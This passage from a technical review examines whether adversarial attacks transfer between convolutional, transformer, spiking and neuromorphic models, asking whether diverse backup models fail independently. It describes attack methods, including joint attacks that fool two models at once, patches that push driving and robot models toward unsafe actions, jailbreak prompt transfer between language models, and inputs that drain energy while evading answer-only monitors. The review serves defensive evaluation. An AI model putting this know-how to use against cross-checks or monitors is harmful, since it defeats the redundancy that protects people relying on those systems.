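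Another explanation is geometric. A classifier divides the space of possible pictures into regions, one for each label. Two accurate classifiers agree on most real pictures, so the boundaries between their regions may lie close together, even if the classifiers use different features. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) measured the distances between different models' boundaries and found them small. They also constructed cases in which attacks did not transfer.

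A simple case with straight boundaries shows what determines transfer. Let d be the distance from a picture to the target's boundary, and let θ be the angle between the quickest way across the source's boundary and the quickest way across the target's. If the attacker moves the picture a distance s straight towards the source's boundary, it comes s · cos θ closer to the target's. The target fails when

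s · cos θ > d

Suppose both boundaries are one unit away and cos θ is 0.5. An attack that stops just past the source's boundary fools only the source, but one that continues beyond two units fools both models. Transfer can therefore be weak because the models are sensitive to different changes, or because the target is harder to fool in any direction. In either case, a larger change can still fool the target unless cos θ is zero or negative. Real networks have curved boundaries, so this is only an approximation that applies near the original picture.

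Nakkiran (2019) showed in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* that shared features cannot explain every attack. He built adversarial examples that fooled one network but hardly transferred, and a new network trained on them learned nothing useful about real pictures. The two explanations are compatible, since networks that learn the same features tend to draw similar boundaries. A new architecture will probably inherit much of the old one's weakness unless it learns different features from the same data.

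### Early findings, 2013 to 2021

Researchers noticed that attacks transfer between models almost as soon as they discovered adversarial examples for deep networks. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that many pictures altered to fool one network also fooled networks with a different number of layers, or networks trained on separate data. In *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) found the same across quite different methods, including decision trees. Their altered pictures of handwritten digits fooled a classifier hosted by Amazon about 96% of the time and one hosted by Google about 89% of the time.

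In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) could easily make several large image classifiers mislabel the same altered picture, but could rarely make all the classifiers give a specific wrong label chosen in advance. Their results improved when they built each attack against several models at once.

Mahmood, Mahmood and van Dijk (2021) found in *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples* that attacks did not readily transfer between vision transformers and convolutional networks. But in the same year, Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues argued in *On Improving Adversarial Transferability of Vision Transformers* that existing attacks had made poor use of transformers as source models. Transfer improved when they adapted the attack to the transformer's structure.

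### Convolutional networks and transformers today

A more recent test seems to confirm that transformers resist attacks built against convolutional networks. In *NAT*, Nakka and Alahi (2025) trained 40 generators, each of which alters pictures to disrupt one unit in a middle layer of VGG-16, an older convolutional network. They ranked the generators mainly by their success on another convolutional network, then tested them on 5,000 pictures and 41 classifiers. No colour value could change by more than 10 on the 0 to 255 scale.

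| Target models | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 40 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 convolutional networks | 84.0% | 93.9% | 96.2% |
| 7 transformers | 25.0% | 44.9% | 53.5% |
| 18 "hybrid or efficient" models | 53.6% | 74.1% | 79.1% |

An attacker who makes several attempts on a picture, each using a different generator, needs only one to succeed. If every attempt on a transformer had an independent 25% chance, ten attempts would succeed at least once on 94% of the pictures. The actual figure was 45%, so either later attempts were weaker or many attempts failed on the same pictures. A designer who tests only one attempt will still underestimate how often an attacker who can try again will succeed.

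We can learn little from the last row about models that combine convolution and attention, because it includes ConvNeXt and EfficientNet, which are convolutional networks, and Mixer, which uses neither convolution nor attention in the usual sense. Single-attempt rates within this group range from 19% to 92%. Even among the convolutional networks, AlexNet, from 2012, changed its label on only 50% of the pictures.

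How an attack uses its source can matter more than the difference in architecture. The simplest repeated attack works out, for each colour value in the picture, whether raising or lowering it would increase the source's error. It moves every value a small step in the harmful direction, then repeats the calculation:

new picture = old picture + α · sign(gradient of the error)

The attacker keeps the total change within a fixed limit. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) allowed a maximum change of 16 per colour value, made in ten steps of 1.6. They tested many published attacks on the same 1,000 pictures, usually building them against ResNet-50. The group averages below are calculated from their rates for single models.

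| Attack built on ResNet-50 | 3 other convolutional networks | 4 transformers | ViT alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain repeated steps (I-FGSM) | 29% | 12% | 7.5% |
| Steps with momentum (MI-FGSM) | 50% | 23% | 14.5% |
| Search for flat regions (MEF) | 94% | 82% | 68.4% |
| Random variation of the source (OPS) | 99% | 95% | 90.6% |

ViT is the original vision transformer. One of the other three in that column, Visformer, also uses convolution.

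The plain attack fools ResNet-50 almost every time, but it exploits quirks that other models lack. Momentum carries part of each step's direction into the next, which makes the search steadier. MEF looks for altered pictures that still fool the model when altered slightly more, so success doesn't depend on the exact position of one model's decision boundary. OPS varies both the picture and the source model as it searches. As the attacks improve, the gap between the two groups of targets almost closes.

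An attack built against several convolutional networks at once also transfers better to transformers. The momentum attack fooled the four transformers on 23% of pictures when it was built against ResNet-50 alone, and on 54% when it was built against four convolutional networks. A change that fools several convolutional networks seems more likely to disrupt features that transformers also use. The result fits the feature explanation, but the geometric one could also account for it.

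In the opposite direction, attacks built on the transformer ViT did not consistently fool other transformers more often than they fooled convolutional networks. One attack, TGR, fooled the four convolutional networks and the three other transformers equally often, on 69% of pictures. The strongest, LL2S, fooled the convolutional networks on 84% and the transformers on 86%. Another, ATA, fooled the convolutional network VGG-16 on 87% of pictures but the transformer Swin on only 8%.

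Attacks from ViT mostly did not work much better on other transformers, as they should have if convolutional networks and transformers had largely separate weaknesses. Part of the low success rate from convolutional networks to transformers may therefore come from these transformers being harder to fool in general. *Latent Danger Zone* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) offers a different explanation, that an attack on a convolutional network may exploit its reliance on texture, which a transformer may not share. Both explanations could be true, but neither would make a transformer a reliable safeguard against the strongest attacks in the benchmark.

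### Robust models as sources of attack

Adversarial training, a common defence, trains a model on altered pictures with the correct labels. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) report that attacks built on a model trained this way can also work better against other models. They assembled 36 convolutional and transformer architectures, each in a normally trained and an adversarially trained version. Testing every pair was impractical, so they used eight small models as sources and sixteen larger ones as targets, with 2,000 pictures and a perturbation budget of 16.

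Averages over their results for normally trained targets show what the change of source does. All three columns of figures show the targets' accuracy, so a lower number after an attack means better transfer:

| Source and target | Before attack | Attack from a normal source | Attack from an adversarially trained source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional to convolutional | 77% | 27% | 22% |
| Convolutional to transformer | 84% | 52% | 35% |
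| Transformer to convolutional | 77% | 41% | 34% |
| Transformer to transformer | 84% | 34% | 39% |

The gain was largest for attacks transferred from convolutional networks to the transformer, where ordinary attacks did worst. Between closely related models, normal sources sometimes worked better, as in the last row, which covers only one pair (a small and a larger version of ViT).

Attacks built on normally trained models reduced the average accuracy of adversarially trained targets from 64% to 48%, while those built on adversarially trained models reduced it to 13%. If all the models in a system have received the same defence, an attack built on one may therefore work against the rest.

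Awad and colleagues attribute this to the features that adversarially trained models learn. These models rely less on fine texture and more on recognisable parts of an object, such as an ostrich's head and legs. Other models use the same parts, so changes that disrupt those parts transfer well. The explanation is plausible, but it rests largely on visual comparisons of what a few models respond to. The explanation also suggests that transfer does not depend only on fragile features, because adversarial training is supposed to reduce a model's reliance on them.

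The researchers trained the defended models against changes of up to 2 per colour value but attacked them with changes of up to 16. The result therefore shows that such models share weaknesses far outside the range of their training, but not that they also fail together under the small changes the defence was meant to stop.

### Driving and robot models

Vision-language models combine an image encoder, which turns a picture into numbers, with a language model that interprets them. Models with different names may share one of these parts or descend from the same public model. *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation* (Pang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) studies how such ancestry affects attacks on robot-control models, which choose a robot's movements from camera images and written instructions.

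They built a patch covering 5% of the image using only a public vision-language model, then placed it at random positions in the view of simulated robots. One of their targets, OpenVLA, descends from a model named Prismatic-7B. These are its success rates on the robot tasks:

| Patch | What the source shares with OpenVLA | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| none | | 68.8% |
| random noise | | 49.0% |
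| built on PaliGemma-3B | neither language model nor full image encoder | 48.7% |
| built on LLaVA-1.5-7B | language model, but not image encoder | 43.8% |
| built on Prismatic-7B | both, as its direct ancestor | 33.2% |

All the source models in the table are built on transformers, so no one could have predicted these differences from that fact alone. Random noise did more than half as much damage as the best patch. The patch from PaliGemma did no better than noise, but without the noise control it would have looked like a successful transferred attack.

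A shared origin did not guarantee that an attack would transfer either. The robot model π0.5 is derived from PaliGemma, but patches built against PaliGemma barely affected it. It completed 96.6% of tasks without a patch, 94.6% with a random one and 93.6% with the combined attack. Pang and colleagues suggest that further training changed the inherited weights too much, or that the way π0.5 gradually refines its movements smooths out the disturbance. The experiment cannot separate these explanations. An attack built against OpenVLA, a robot model from a different line, was more effective, reducing π0.5's success rate to as little as 82.9%.

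Attacks also transfer at high rates between driving models, but the reasons are less clear. *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues, 2025) tested three models, Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD, in a driving simulator. Patches were placed on a bus shelter near a crosswalk and on a billboard beside a highway. In the crosswalk test, a patch succeeded if it made a model recommend an unsafe action, such as accelerating towards a pedestrian. Patches there succeeded in 72% to 84% of cases on the model they were built for and in 58% to 72% on the others. On the highway, the ranges were 74% to 86% and 62% to 74%.

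The study attributes much of the transfer to similar image encoders and groups Dolphins with LeapVAD for this reason. But in the crosswalk test, patches transferred between OmniDrive and LeapVAD succeeded more often (69% and 72%) than those transferred between Dolphins and LeapVAD (62% and 65%). The published ratios don't show this because the paper reports 0.85 for transfer from LeapVAD to OmniDrive, whereas its own formula, success on the target divided by success on the source, gives 1.01.

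Fernandez and colleagues compared drives with the patches to drives without any patch, but not to drives with random patches. Pure chance is a less likely explanation because the patches targeted a particular unsafe action, but random patches would have shown how much of the effect came from a distracting picture alone. The three models also differ mainly in their components and how those components are connected, so the study gives little evidence about what would happen if one driving model used recurrence instead of attention.

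### Hostile prompts and language models

Hostile prompts can carry over between language models from different developers, but unevenly. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) developed prompts on open models and tested them on commercial ones. The prompts often worked on GPT-3.5 but only about 2% of the time on Claude 2. One of the open models was trained on ChatGPT conversations, which may be why the prompts worked better on OpenAI's models than on others.

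*Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2024) found that attacks transferred inconsistently among 13 open models. Models tuned on human or automated preferences between answers were much harder to attack than models tuned only on example answers. Later training can therefore affect whether an attack works, even when models share an architecture.

Internal similarity between two models seems to be a better predictor of whether an attack transfers than who developed them. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) compared 20 open models. Hostile prompts transferred more often between models that represented harmless text in similar ways. Prompts that worked more reliably on the source model also transferred better.

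This evidence comes almost entirely from transformers. Hidden instructions worked on both Jamba and Llama models, which suggests that recurrence does not stop simple attacks, but the test did not measure whether each individual attack transferred. By contrast, attacks on Mamba's state have no counterpart in a pure transformer.

### Why published rates disagree

The measured success of the same attack can vary widely between studies. An attack named LTP fooled the transformer Swin on 18% of pictures in Nakka and Alahi's test and on 94% in Wang and colleagues' benchmark. The benchmark allowed each colour value to change by up to 16, compared with 10 in Nakka and Alahi's test. The studies also used different pictures, and may have used different source models and versions of Swin. Either figure, if quoted as the transfer rate to transformers, would mostly reflect the choice of test.

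They also counted success differently. Nakka and Alahi counted every picture whose label changed, even if the original label was wrong, while the benchmark counted every altered picture that the target labelled wrongly, even if it would have mislabelled the original too. The benchmark's method probably explains why attacks of very different strength all scored close to 40% on one defended model. Most of that 40% is presumably the model's ordinary error rate.

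The transfer rate can also depend on whether it is calculated over all pictures or only those that fooled the source model. One simple attack in the benchmark fooled ResNet-50, the model it was built against, on 49% of pictures and ViT on 12%. If every picture that fooled ViT had also fooled ResNet-50, the transfer rate among successful attacks would be 24%, twice the published figure.

An attack's average success rate over several models does not measure how often they fail together. Suppose an attack fools each of three models on half the pictures. It could fool at least one model on anywhere from 50% to 100% of the pictures, and all three on anywhere from zero to 50%. The first share matters to an attacker who needs only one vulnerable vehicle. If a system stops safely whenever its three models disagree, an attacker who wants it to proceed with a wrong answer needs all three to make the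 same mistake.

Making models agree on a chosen wrong answer is much harder than making them err. In the benchmark, an attack named STM, built on ResNet-50, made ViT mislabel 57% of pictures, but made it give a label chosen in advance (a targeted attack) on only 3%. Comparing the models' answers could therefore expose many attacks, even those that transfer well. But it would not detect attacks reliably, because the strongest targeted attack succeeded on 42% of pictures with ViT and 84% with Swin.

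Wang and colleagues conclude that new attacks often appear stronger than they are because their developers compare them unfairly, with weak predecessors or with methods of another kind. Their review lists gradient-based attacks in rough order of publication, and 21 of them come after VMI-FGSM. Ten of those 21 did worse on average than VMI-FGSM in the same test.

The reviewers recommend testing attacks on a varied set of convolutional networks, transformers and defended models, because success on ordinary models does not reliably predict success on defended ones. For example, the TIM attack succeeded less often than the DIM attack on ViT (15% versus 28%), but more often against a defence that cleans up pictures before classifying them (32% versus 20%). The reviewers' own overall averages overstate success on unfamiliar models, because they usually include the source model, which most attacks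 fool almost every time.

### What a low transfer rate means

A low transfer rate means that a particular attack, within a particular budget, seldom works on a model other than the one it was built against. This gives some protection to a system with a backup model, because an attacker who can study only one of the models, and has no better attack, will often fail to defeat both.

A low transfer rate does not show that the models have separate weaknesses, because it may only reflect a poor search. With a stronger attack, the rate from ResNet-50 to ViT rose from 7.5% to 90.6% without any change to either model, so the weakness was already there when the weaker attack missed it. A rate well above the controls is evidence of a shared weakness. A low rate also does not protect against an attacker who can study both models and look for a change that fools both.

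A low transfer rate is better evidence that the target has different weaknesses if strong attacks from several sources also fail, while attacks built on models of the target's own architecture succeed. If the same-architecture attacks fail too, the target may simply be more robust, which would make it a better backup for reasons that have little to do with diversity. We can't infer much from either result about how often the two models share ordinary errors.

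## Do spiking networks and neuromorphic hardware fail differently?

Some spiking networks resist attacks built on transformers, but ordinary convolutional networks resist the same attacks about as well, so spikes are probably not the reason. An attacker who can study both models can find changes to the input that fool both. Neuromorphic chips have faults of their own, but a network's wrong answers come mainly from its weights, and moving the network to a different chip does not correct them. Nearly all the evidence comes from small image classifiers.

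### How a spiking neuron computes

Most spiking networks use the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. At each time step t, the neuron updates a running total V, called the membrane potential, and either sends a spike (O = 1) or stays silent (O = 0):

V(t) = α · V(t−1) + Σ w(i) · S(i, t) − ϑ · O(t−1)

O(t) = 1 if V(t) ≥ ϑ, otherwise 0

S(i, t) is 1 if input i sent a spike at step t, and w(i) is the weight of that input. The factor α, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the old total kept at each step. The last term subtracts the threshold ϑ after a spike, so the neuron has to build up its potential again.

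Suppose the threshold is 1, α is 0.9, and a single input with weight 0.4 spikes at every step. The potential rises to 0.4, then 0.76, then 1.084, and the neuron fires. At the next step the potential drops to 0.376. If α were 0.5, the same input would push the potential towards 0.8 and the neuron would never fire.

This is the same shrink-and-add rule as in Mamba-2, apart from the threshold and the reset. So a spiking network is a kind of recurrent network, even when it classifies a still picture. In that case it usually receives the same pixel values at every time step, and its first layer turns them into spikes.

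### Conversion and direct training

Conversion uses a spiking neuron's firing rate to represent a continuous number. With no leak (α = 1), a threshold of 1 and an input of 0.3 per step, a neuron fires three times in ten steps, a rate of 0.3, which matches the output of a common type of conventional unit. Over five steps, the spiking neuron fires only once, a rate of 0.2. Errors like this build up from layer to layer, so engineers adjust the weights and thresholds after copying the network and often train it a little further.

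Direct training uses the smooth substitute for a spike's missing slope that the first section described. The network still computes its answer with real spikes, and the substitute comes in only when engineers work out how to change the weights. One common choice, the arctan gradient, is

1 / (1 + π² · (V − ϑ)²)

The surrogate gradient equals 1 at the threshold and falls to 0.29 at half a unit away and 0.09 at a full unit. Networks train about equally well with several other curves.

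### When a poorly chosen gradient hides a weakness

The attacks in the previous section mostly rely on gradients too, so an attacker needs a substitute gradient to use them against a spiking network. A poorly chosen substitute can make the attack fail even if the network is easy to fool.

Xu, Mahmood and colleagues (2022), in *Attacking the Spike*, a study they have since revised, measured how much this matters. They ran the same strong attack with seven different gradients, and in one case an eighth, on pictures from CIFAR-10 that each network had labelled correctly. No colour value could change by more than about 8 on the 0 to 255 scale. These are the attack's success rates with the best and worst gradient for each network:

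| Spiking network | Best gradient | Worst gradient |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, converted | 94.1% | 21.8% |
| VGG-16, directly trained | 94.6% | 17.4% |
| SEW ResNet, directly trained | 93.0% | 64.3% |
| VGG-16 with a defence named HIRE | 98.5% | 31.3% |
| ResNet-18 with a defence named DM | 56.0% | 34.1% |
| ResNet-19 with a defence named TIC | 100.0% | 99.7% |

A researcher who used only the worst gradient would conclude that the directly trained VGG-16 withstood 83% of the attacks, when it withstood about 5%. HIRE would also look like a fairly good defence. DM, a form of adversarial training with extra pictures from an image generator, does protect the network, but a network trained this way labels only 67% of unaltered pictures correctly.

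No gradient was best on every network, so a reliable test has to try several. The "piecewise exponential" curve was one of the two worst on both undefended VGG networks but the best on a spiking ResNet trained on ImageNet. According to *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (2025), researchers commonly attack with the same gradient they used for training, which can make a network seem more secure than it is.

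A similar problem affects networks that learn by local rules, in which each layer adjusts itself without an error signal from the whole network. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Spiking Neural Networks Trained by Local Learning* (2025) attributes some of these networks' apparent robustness to obscured gradients and recommends computing the attack on a substitute model.

Some of the robustness may still be real. *Quantifying How Training Gradient Sparsity Affect Spiking Neural Network Accuracy And Robustness* (2025) argues that SEW ResNets are harder to fool because only a few pixels influence their output at any moment, but that this also lowers their accuracy on unaltered pictures. Xu and colleagues' results only partly support the robustness claim. With changes of at most about 1.6 per colour value, the best attack fooled the SEW ResNet on 21% of CIFAR-10 pictures and the directly trained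 VGG-16 on 33%. On CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes, the SEW ResNet did worse, at 72% against 62%. Its advantage on CIFAR-10 almost disappeared with the larger changes in the table.

### Attacks between spiking, convolutional and transformer classifiers

Xu and colleagues measured how well attacks transferred between 12 CIFAR-10 classifiers. Six were spiking networks, of which two were trained directly and four were converted from VGG-16 and ResNet-20, each run with either five or ten time steps. The others were three vision transformers and three convolutional networks. For every pair, the researchers used 1,000 pictures that both models had labelled correctly, so ordinary errors could not inflate the results. They tried four attacks and reported the highest success rate.

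The table groups their results and leaves out attacks on the same network they were built on, as well as one unusual convolutional network, BiT:

| Attack built on | SEW ResNet (spiking, direct) | VGG-16 (spiking, direct) | Converted spiking networks | Conventional VGG-16 and ResNet-20 | Vision transformers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformers | 8–11% | 10–14% | 12–22% | 10–20% | 55–89% |
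| Conventional VGG-16 and ResNet-20 | 14–15% | 65–67% | 74–99% | 82–83% | 11–20% |
| SEW ResNet | | 19% | 17–21% | 20% | 5–9% |
| Spiking VGG-16, direct | 15% | | 46–52% | 44–52% | 7–10% |
| Converted spiking networks | 10–14% | 26–45% | 30–98% | 29–79% | 4–9% |

Converting a conventional network into a spiking one gives almost no protection against attacks built on the original. These attacks fooled the converted spiking versions on 98.1% to 99.1% of pictures, as we would expect from networks with largely the same weights.

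Xu and colleagues found that a directly trained spiking VGG-16 misclassified 65% of the attacks built on the conventional VGG-16 and 67% of those built on ResNet-20. These results contradict their claim that directly trained spiking networks, unlike converted ones, do not share the weaknesses of convolutional networks. Of the directly trained networks, only the SEW ResNet fits that claim.

Attacks from the transformers also transferred poorly to a conventional network, so low transfer is not unique to spiking networks. The attacks fooled VGG-16 on 9.9% to 13.0% of pictures, about as rarely as they fooled the directly trained spiking networks. A designer who wanted a backup that withstands these attacks could therefore have chosen an ordinary convolutional network.

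BiT's results suggest that how well attacks transfer depends on more than whether a network is convolutional or a transformer. BiT is convolutional, yet transformer attacks fooled it on 43% to 60% of pictures, while attacks built on BiT fooled VGG-16, a conventional convolutional network, on only 6%. Xu and colleagues suspect that the causes are BiT's initial training on a much larger collection of photographs and the unusual image size they used. The transformers' accuracy of around 99%, close to BiT's and well above VGG-16's 92%, suggests that they were also first trained on a larger collection.

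The SEW ResNet is the best candidate for a model with weaknesses the others don't share. Attacks built on the other 11 models fooled it on at most 15.3% of pictures, but attacks built on the SEW ResNet itself fooled it on 92%, so it is not robust in general. Attacks built on the other directly trained spiking network fooled it no more often than those built on conventional networks, so its resistance probably comes from something particular to this network. It would also be a poor replacement for a transformer in ordinary use, because it gets 19% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures wrong, compared with about 1% for the large transformer ViT-L-16.

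In the transfer test, attacks built on a converted network fooled that same network on only 49% to 68% of pictures. These low rates probably reflect a problem with the attack or the measurement rather than real resistance, because attacks built on the five-step VGG-16 fooled its ten-step version on 97% of pictures in the same test, and the same kind of attack fooled a converted VGG-16 on 94% in the gradient test. The transfer rates from converted networks to other models may also be too low.

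### An attack aimed at both models

An attack built on one model does not look for changes that also fool the other. Xu and colleagues therefore developed an attack that uses information from both models at once, called MDSE. They counted it as successful only if both models gave a wrong label. The first column of figures shows the best result from ordinary attacks built on either model alone, and the second shows an earlier attack on several models, SAGA, in which both models had equal weight:

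| Pair, on CIFAR-10 | Built on one model | SAGA | MDSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L-16 and SEW ResNet | 12.5% | 23.9% | 96.8% |
| ViT-L-16 and directly trained spiking VGG-16 | 10.7% | 52.4% | 97.8% |
| ViT-L-16 and converted ResNet | 16.0% | 36.6% | 99.0% |
| SEW ResNet and converted VGG-16 | 15.3% | 18.4% | 73.4% |
| Two defended spiking networks (DM and TIC) | 8.6% | 7.1% | 25.4% |

The first row is decisive evidence that the transformer and the SEW ResNet do not fail independently. For almost every picture, there was a small change that fooled both, even though ordinary attacks defeated both on at most one picture in eight. An attack on the transformer alone, ViT-L-16, succeeded 99% of the time, so adding the spiking network reduced the success rate of an attacker who knew both models by only about two percentage points.

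MDSE's special treatment of spiking gradients does not fully explain this result. When Xu and colleagues ran an older attack on the SEW ResNet and a conventional VGG-16 together, it fooled both on 86.6% of pictures, compared with 90.4% for MDSE.

The geometry from the previous section explains how both results can be true. Suppose a picture lies one unit from each model's decision boundary. If the angle θ between the quickest ways across the two boundaries is 90 degrees, an attack on one model does not transfer to the other. But the shortest change that crosses both boundaries has length

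1 / cos(θ/2)

which is only 1.41 units at 90 degrees. Even at 120 degrees, where an attack on one model moves the picture away from the other's boundary, two units are enough. This is again only a rough guide, partly because the limit in these experiments applies to each colour value separately. Still, it shows why low transfer in both directions gives little protection if the attacker's limit is larger than the minimum needed for one model.

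As with ordinary errors, the overlap between the two models' failures depends on the inputs, which here are chosen by an attacker. The spiking network is usually right on pictures altered to fool only the transformer, so it would be a useful check on those, but it is almost always wrong on pictures altered to fool both. To fool both, the attacker must have full access to both models, so keeping one of them secret may protect a system more than using a spiking network as one of them.

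MDSE's success rates also include cases where the two models give different wrong labels, which comparing their answers would reveal. The published rates do not show how many such cases there were.

The last two rows of the table further weaken the case for mixing architectures. MDSE was less successful against two spiking networks than against a transformer and a spiking network, and it was least successful against two spiking networks that had received different defences. The drawback of the defended pair is DM's low accuracy on ordinary pictures.

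On other datasets, ordinary attacks had different success rates, but MDSE reached similar ones. On ImageNet, with changes twice as large, ordinary attacks fooled both ViT-L-16 and a SEW ResNet on 66.1% of pictures, and MDSE fooled both on 97.3%. The low transfer rates on CIFAR-10 therefore do not represent transformers and spiking networks in general.

### Failures peculiar to spiking networks

Two systems may fail on the same input in different ways. In *Fluently Lying*, Kang and Baek (2026) ran a standard attack on four spiking object detectors, which draw boxes around the things they recognise in a picture. Three of them lost nearly all their boxes, as did the conventional detector YOLOv3-tiny. The fourth, EMS-YOLO, kept 71% of its boxes, but nearly all were wrong, and its accuracy score fell from 0.528 to 0.042.

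A safety system that raises an alarm when detections suddenly disappear would catch YOLOv3-tiny's failure but not EMS-YOLO's. Kang and Baek suggest that the way EMS-YOLO computes may explain the difference, because it was the only one of the four detectors that met their conditions for running on a neuromorphic chip. But one detector is not enough to establish this, and EMS-YOLO differs from the others in other ways too. The difference also nearly vanished under the strongest attack tested, in which EMS-YOLO lost 89% of its boxes. If one detector were the backup for the other, both would still have failed, although comparing their outputs would at least reveal a conflict.

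Spiking networks are also vulnerable to changes in timing. They often take their input from event cameras, whose pixels report changes in brightness individually instead of producing full frames. Yu et al. (2026), in *Time Is All It Takes*, shifted the timing of events without adding or removing any. On a dataset of hand gestures, they fooled networks more than 90% of the time while moving fewer than 2% of the events. A backup that uses an ordinary photograph of the same scene receives no such timing information, so this attack could not work on it in the same form.

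An attacker can also leave the answer alone and drain the battery. On an event-driven chip, each spike costs energy at every connection it crosses, so

energy ≈ number of spike deliveries × energy per delivery

In *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs*, Raptis and Stratigopoulos (2026) altered the inputs of three spiking networks so that the networks needed 1.5 to 2.6 times as many operations. The gesture network's estimated energy per input on Intel's first Loihi chip rose from 9.0 to 22.2 millijoules. The networks still gave the same answer at least 98% of the time, so a monitor that only checks answers would not detect the change.

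The practical danger seems modest so far. Finding the best alteration for one gesture took about four minutes on a powerful graphics processor. A fixed pattern that works on every input raised the number of operations by only 9% to 24% and reduced accuracy by about 6 to 10 points. The researchers estimated that a gesture sensor running once a second would lose about 7 watt-hours a year to this pattern, less than one charge of a typical phone. They based the estimate on a published energy figure for the chip, not on measurements. A conventional network does nearly the same number of multiplications for every picture of a given size, so altered inputs would rarely drain its battery in this way.

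### Faults of the chip and errors of the network

Neuromorphic chips can be analogue or digital. In an analogue chip such as BrainScaleS-2, from Heidelberg University, a physical voltage represents the membrane potential. Transistors vary slightly, so neurons with the same settings behave slightly differently. In the example above, a neuron whose threshold was 1.1 instead of 1 would fire one step later. Some experimental chips also store weights as the electrical resistance of a material, which can drift over time.

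Loihi 2 and SpiNNaker 2 are digital. They treat any voltage in a given range as a zero or a one, so small variations between transistors normally have no effect on the result. Their faults therefore resemble those of conventional processors more closely:

| Fault | In a conventional digital processor? | Independent of faults there? |
|---|---|---|
| Variation and drift in analogue parts | not in this form | mostly, unless heat or a power problem affects both |
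| Rounding of weights to few bits | yes, on many AI chips | no random fault at all, since every copy rounds in the same way |
| Flipped bits in memory | yes | yes for random flips, no for a shared cause |
| Dropped or reordered spikes | no direct equivalent | mostly, but a very busy input can trigger it |

Low precision alone seems to do little harm in small networks. When Büchel, Lenz and colleagues (2021) rounded the weights of a digit classifier to 8 bits in *Adversarial Attacks on Spiking Convolutional Neural Networks for Event-based Vision*, its accuracy went from 85.05% to 85.2%. They also cite work by Stutz and others showing that conventional AI accelerators are sensitive to errors in the memory that holds their weights, so this weakness is not unique to neuromorphic chips.

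Deliberate attacks on hardware can be a common cause of failure across architectures. The survey *Emerging Threats and Countermeasures in Neuromorphic Systems* (2026) covers attacks that disturb a chip's memory or computation, as well as malicious circuits added during manufacture. Raptis and Stratigopoulos describe an attack by Yang and others that flips a few bits in memory by rapidly accessing neighbouring cells. The flipped bits lower the neurons' thresholds, so the neurons fire too easily. This technique, RowHammer, originally targeted the memory of ordinary computers. Two different processors that use the same type of memory chip could both be vulnerable to it.

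A second chip does not protect against errors that both copies of a network have learned. Suppose a network misjudges 1% of inputs and its chip produces a fault on another 0.01%, so the system fails on about 1.01% of inputs. If a converted copy runs on a neuromorphic chip with equally rare, independent faults but has learned the same errors, both systems still fail on the same 1%. The second chip removes almost all the hardware failures, but these were only about a hundredth of the total.

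### Tests on physical chips

Büchel and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that attacks designed in simulation also work on a neuromorphic chip. They calculated attacks on a spiking gesture classifier simulated on an ordinary computer, then sent the altered inputs to Speck2b, a chip from SynSense. The attacks fooled the simulated network on 93.3% of 777 samples and the chip on 88.1%.

The small difference has plausible physical causes. Speck2b has no clock that divides time into steps, so events can reach a neuron in a slightly different order than in the simulation. It also stores weights in 8 bits and can drop events when too many arrive at once. Büchel and colleagues also note that some timing information was lost when they converted the simulated inputs back into separate events.

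They also designed patches, small patterns of flickering events meant to make the network output one particular gesture. Averaged over the 11 gestures, these succeeded 77% of the time in simulation and 68% on the chip. Random patches succeeded 19% and 20% of the time, so most of the effect came from the design. One patch, for the gesture "arm roll", fell from 64% in simulation to 5% on the chip, apparently because the chip could not process all the patch's events. The same limit could presumably also make the chip drop useful events from a busy scene.

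This experiment isolates the effect of the chip because the chip and the simulation used practically the same network. It does not show whether a transformer would have failed on the same inputs.

Other chip tests are recent. Kaczmarek (2026), in *Benchmarking the Energy Cost of Assurance in Neuromorphic Edge Robotics*, ran a defence against timing attacks on BrainChip's Akida AKD1000 processor, mainly to measure the defence's energy use. Raptis and Stratigopoulos cite their own conference paper, dated September 2026, on attacks against a physical Loihi chip.

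There appear to be no published tests that compare Loihi 2, SpiNNaker 2 or BrainScaleS-2 with a transformer on a conventional processor, either on the same adversarial inputs or on their ordinary errors. Claims that a backup running on these chips would fail independently of the main system therefore rest on analogies with small classifiers.

### Language models on neuromorphic chips

Researchers have run language models on neuromorphic hardware, but mainly to save energy. *Spike-driven Large Language Model* (2026) describes work by Zhu and others on systems of several Loihi 2 chips. Each weight in these models has only three possible values, or about 1.58 bits. Compared with edge GPUs, the small graphics processors used in robots and portable devices, the systems reportedly used up to ten times less energy and ran four times as fast. That comparison suggests the models were small enough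 for such devices and far smaller than the leading commercial systems.

Chip memory limits how large these models can be. According to *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2* (2025), the largest Loihi 2 system combines 1,152 chips and holds up to 128 billion connections, or about 111 million per chip. If every weight needed its own connection, a model with 7 billion parameters would take at least 63 chips, and the 76-billion-parameter version of SpikingBrain would take nearly 700. These storage minimums don't show that models of that size have run on Loihi 2.

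A single SpiNNaker 2 chip is more limited. *Efficient Deployment of Spiking Neural Networks on SpiNNaker2 for DVS Gesture Recognition* (2025) reports that the chip has 19 megabytes of internal memory, enough for about 19 million weights at 8 bits each, and 2 gigabytes of slower external memory. At the same precision, a 7-billion-parameter model would need the external memory of at least four chips. *The SpiNNaker2 chip* (2026) cites published work on language modelling with a single chip.

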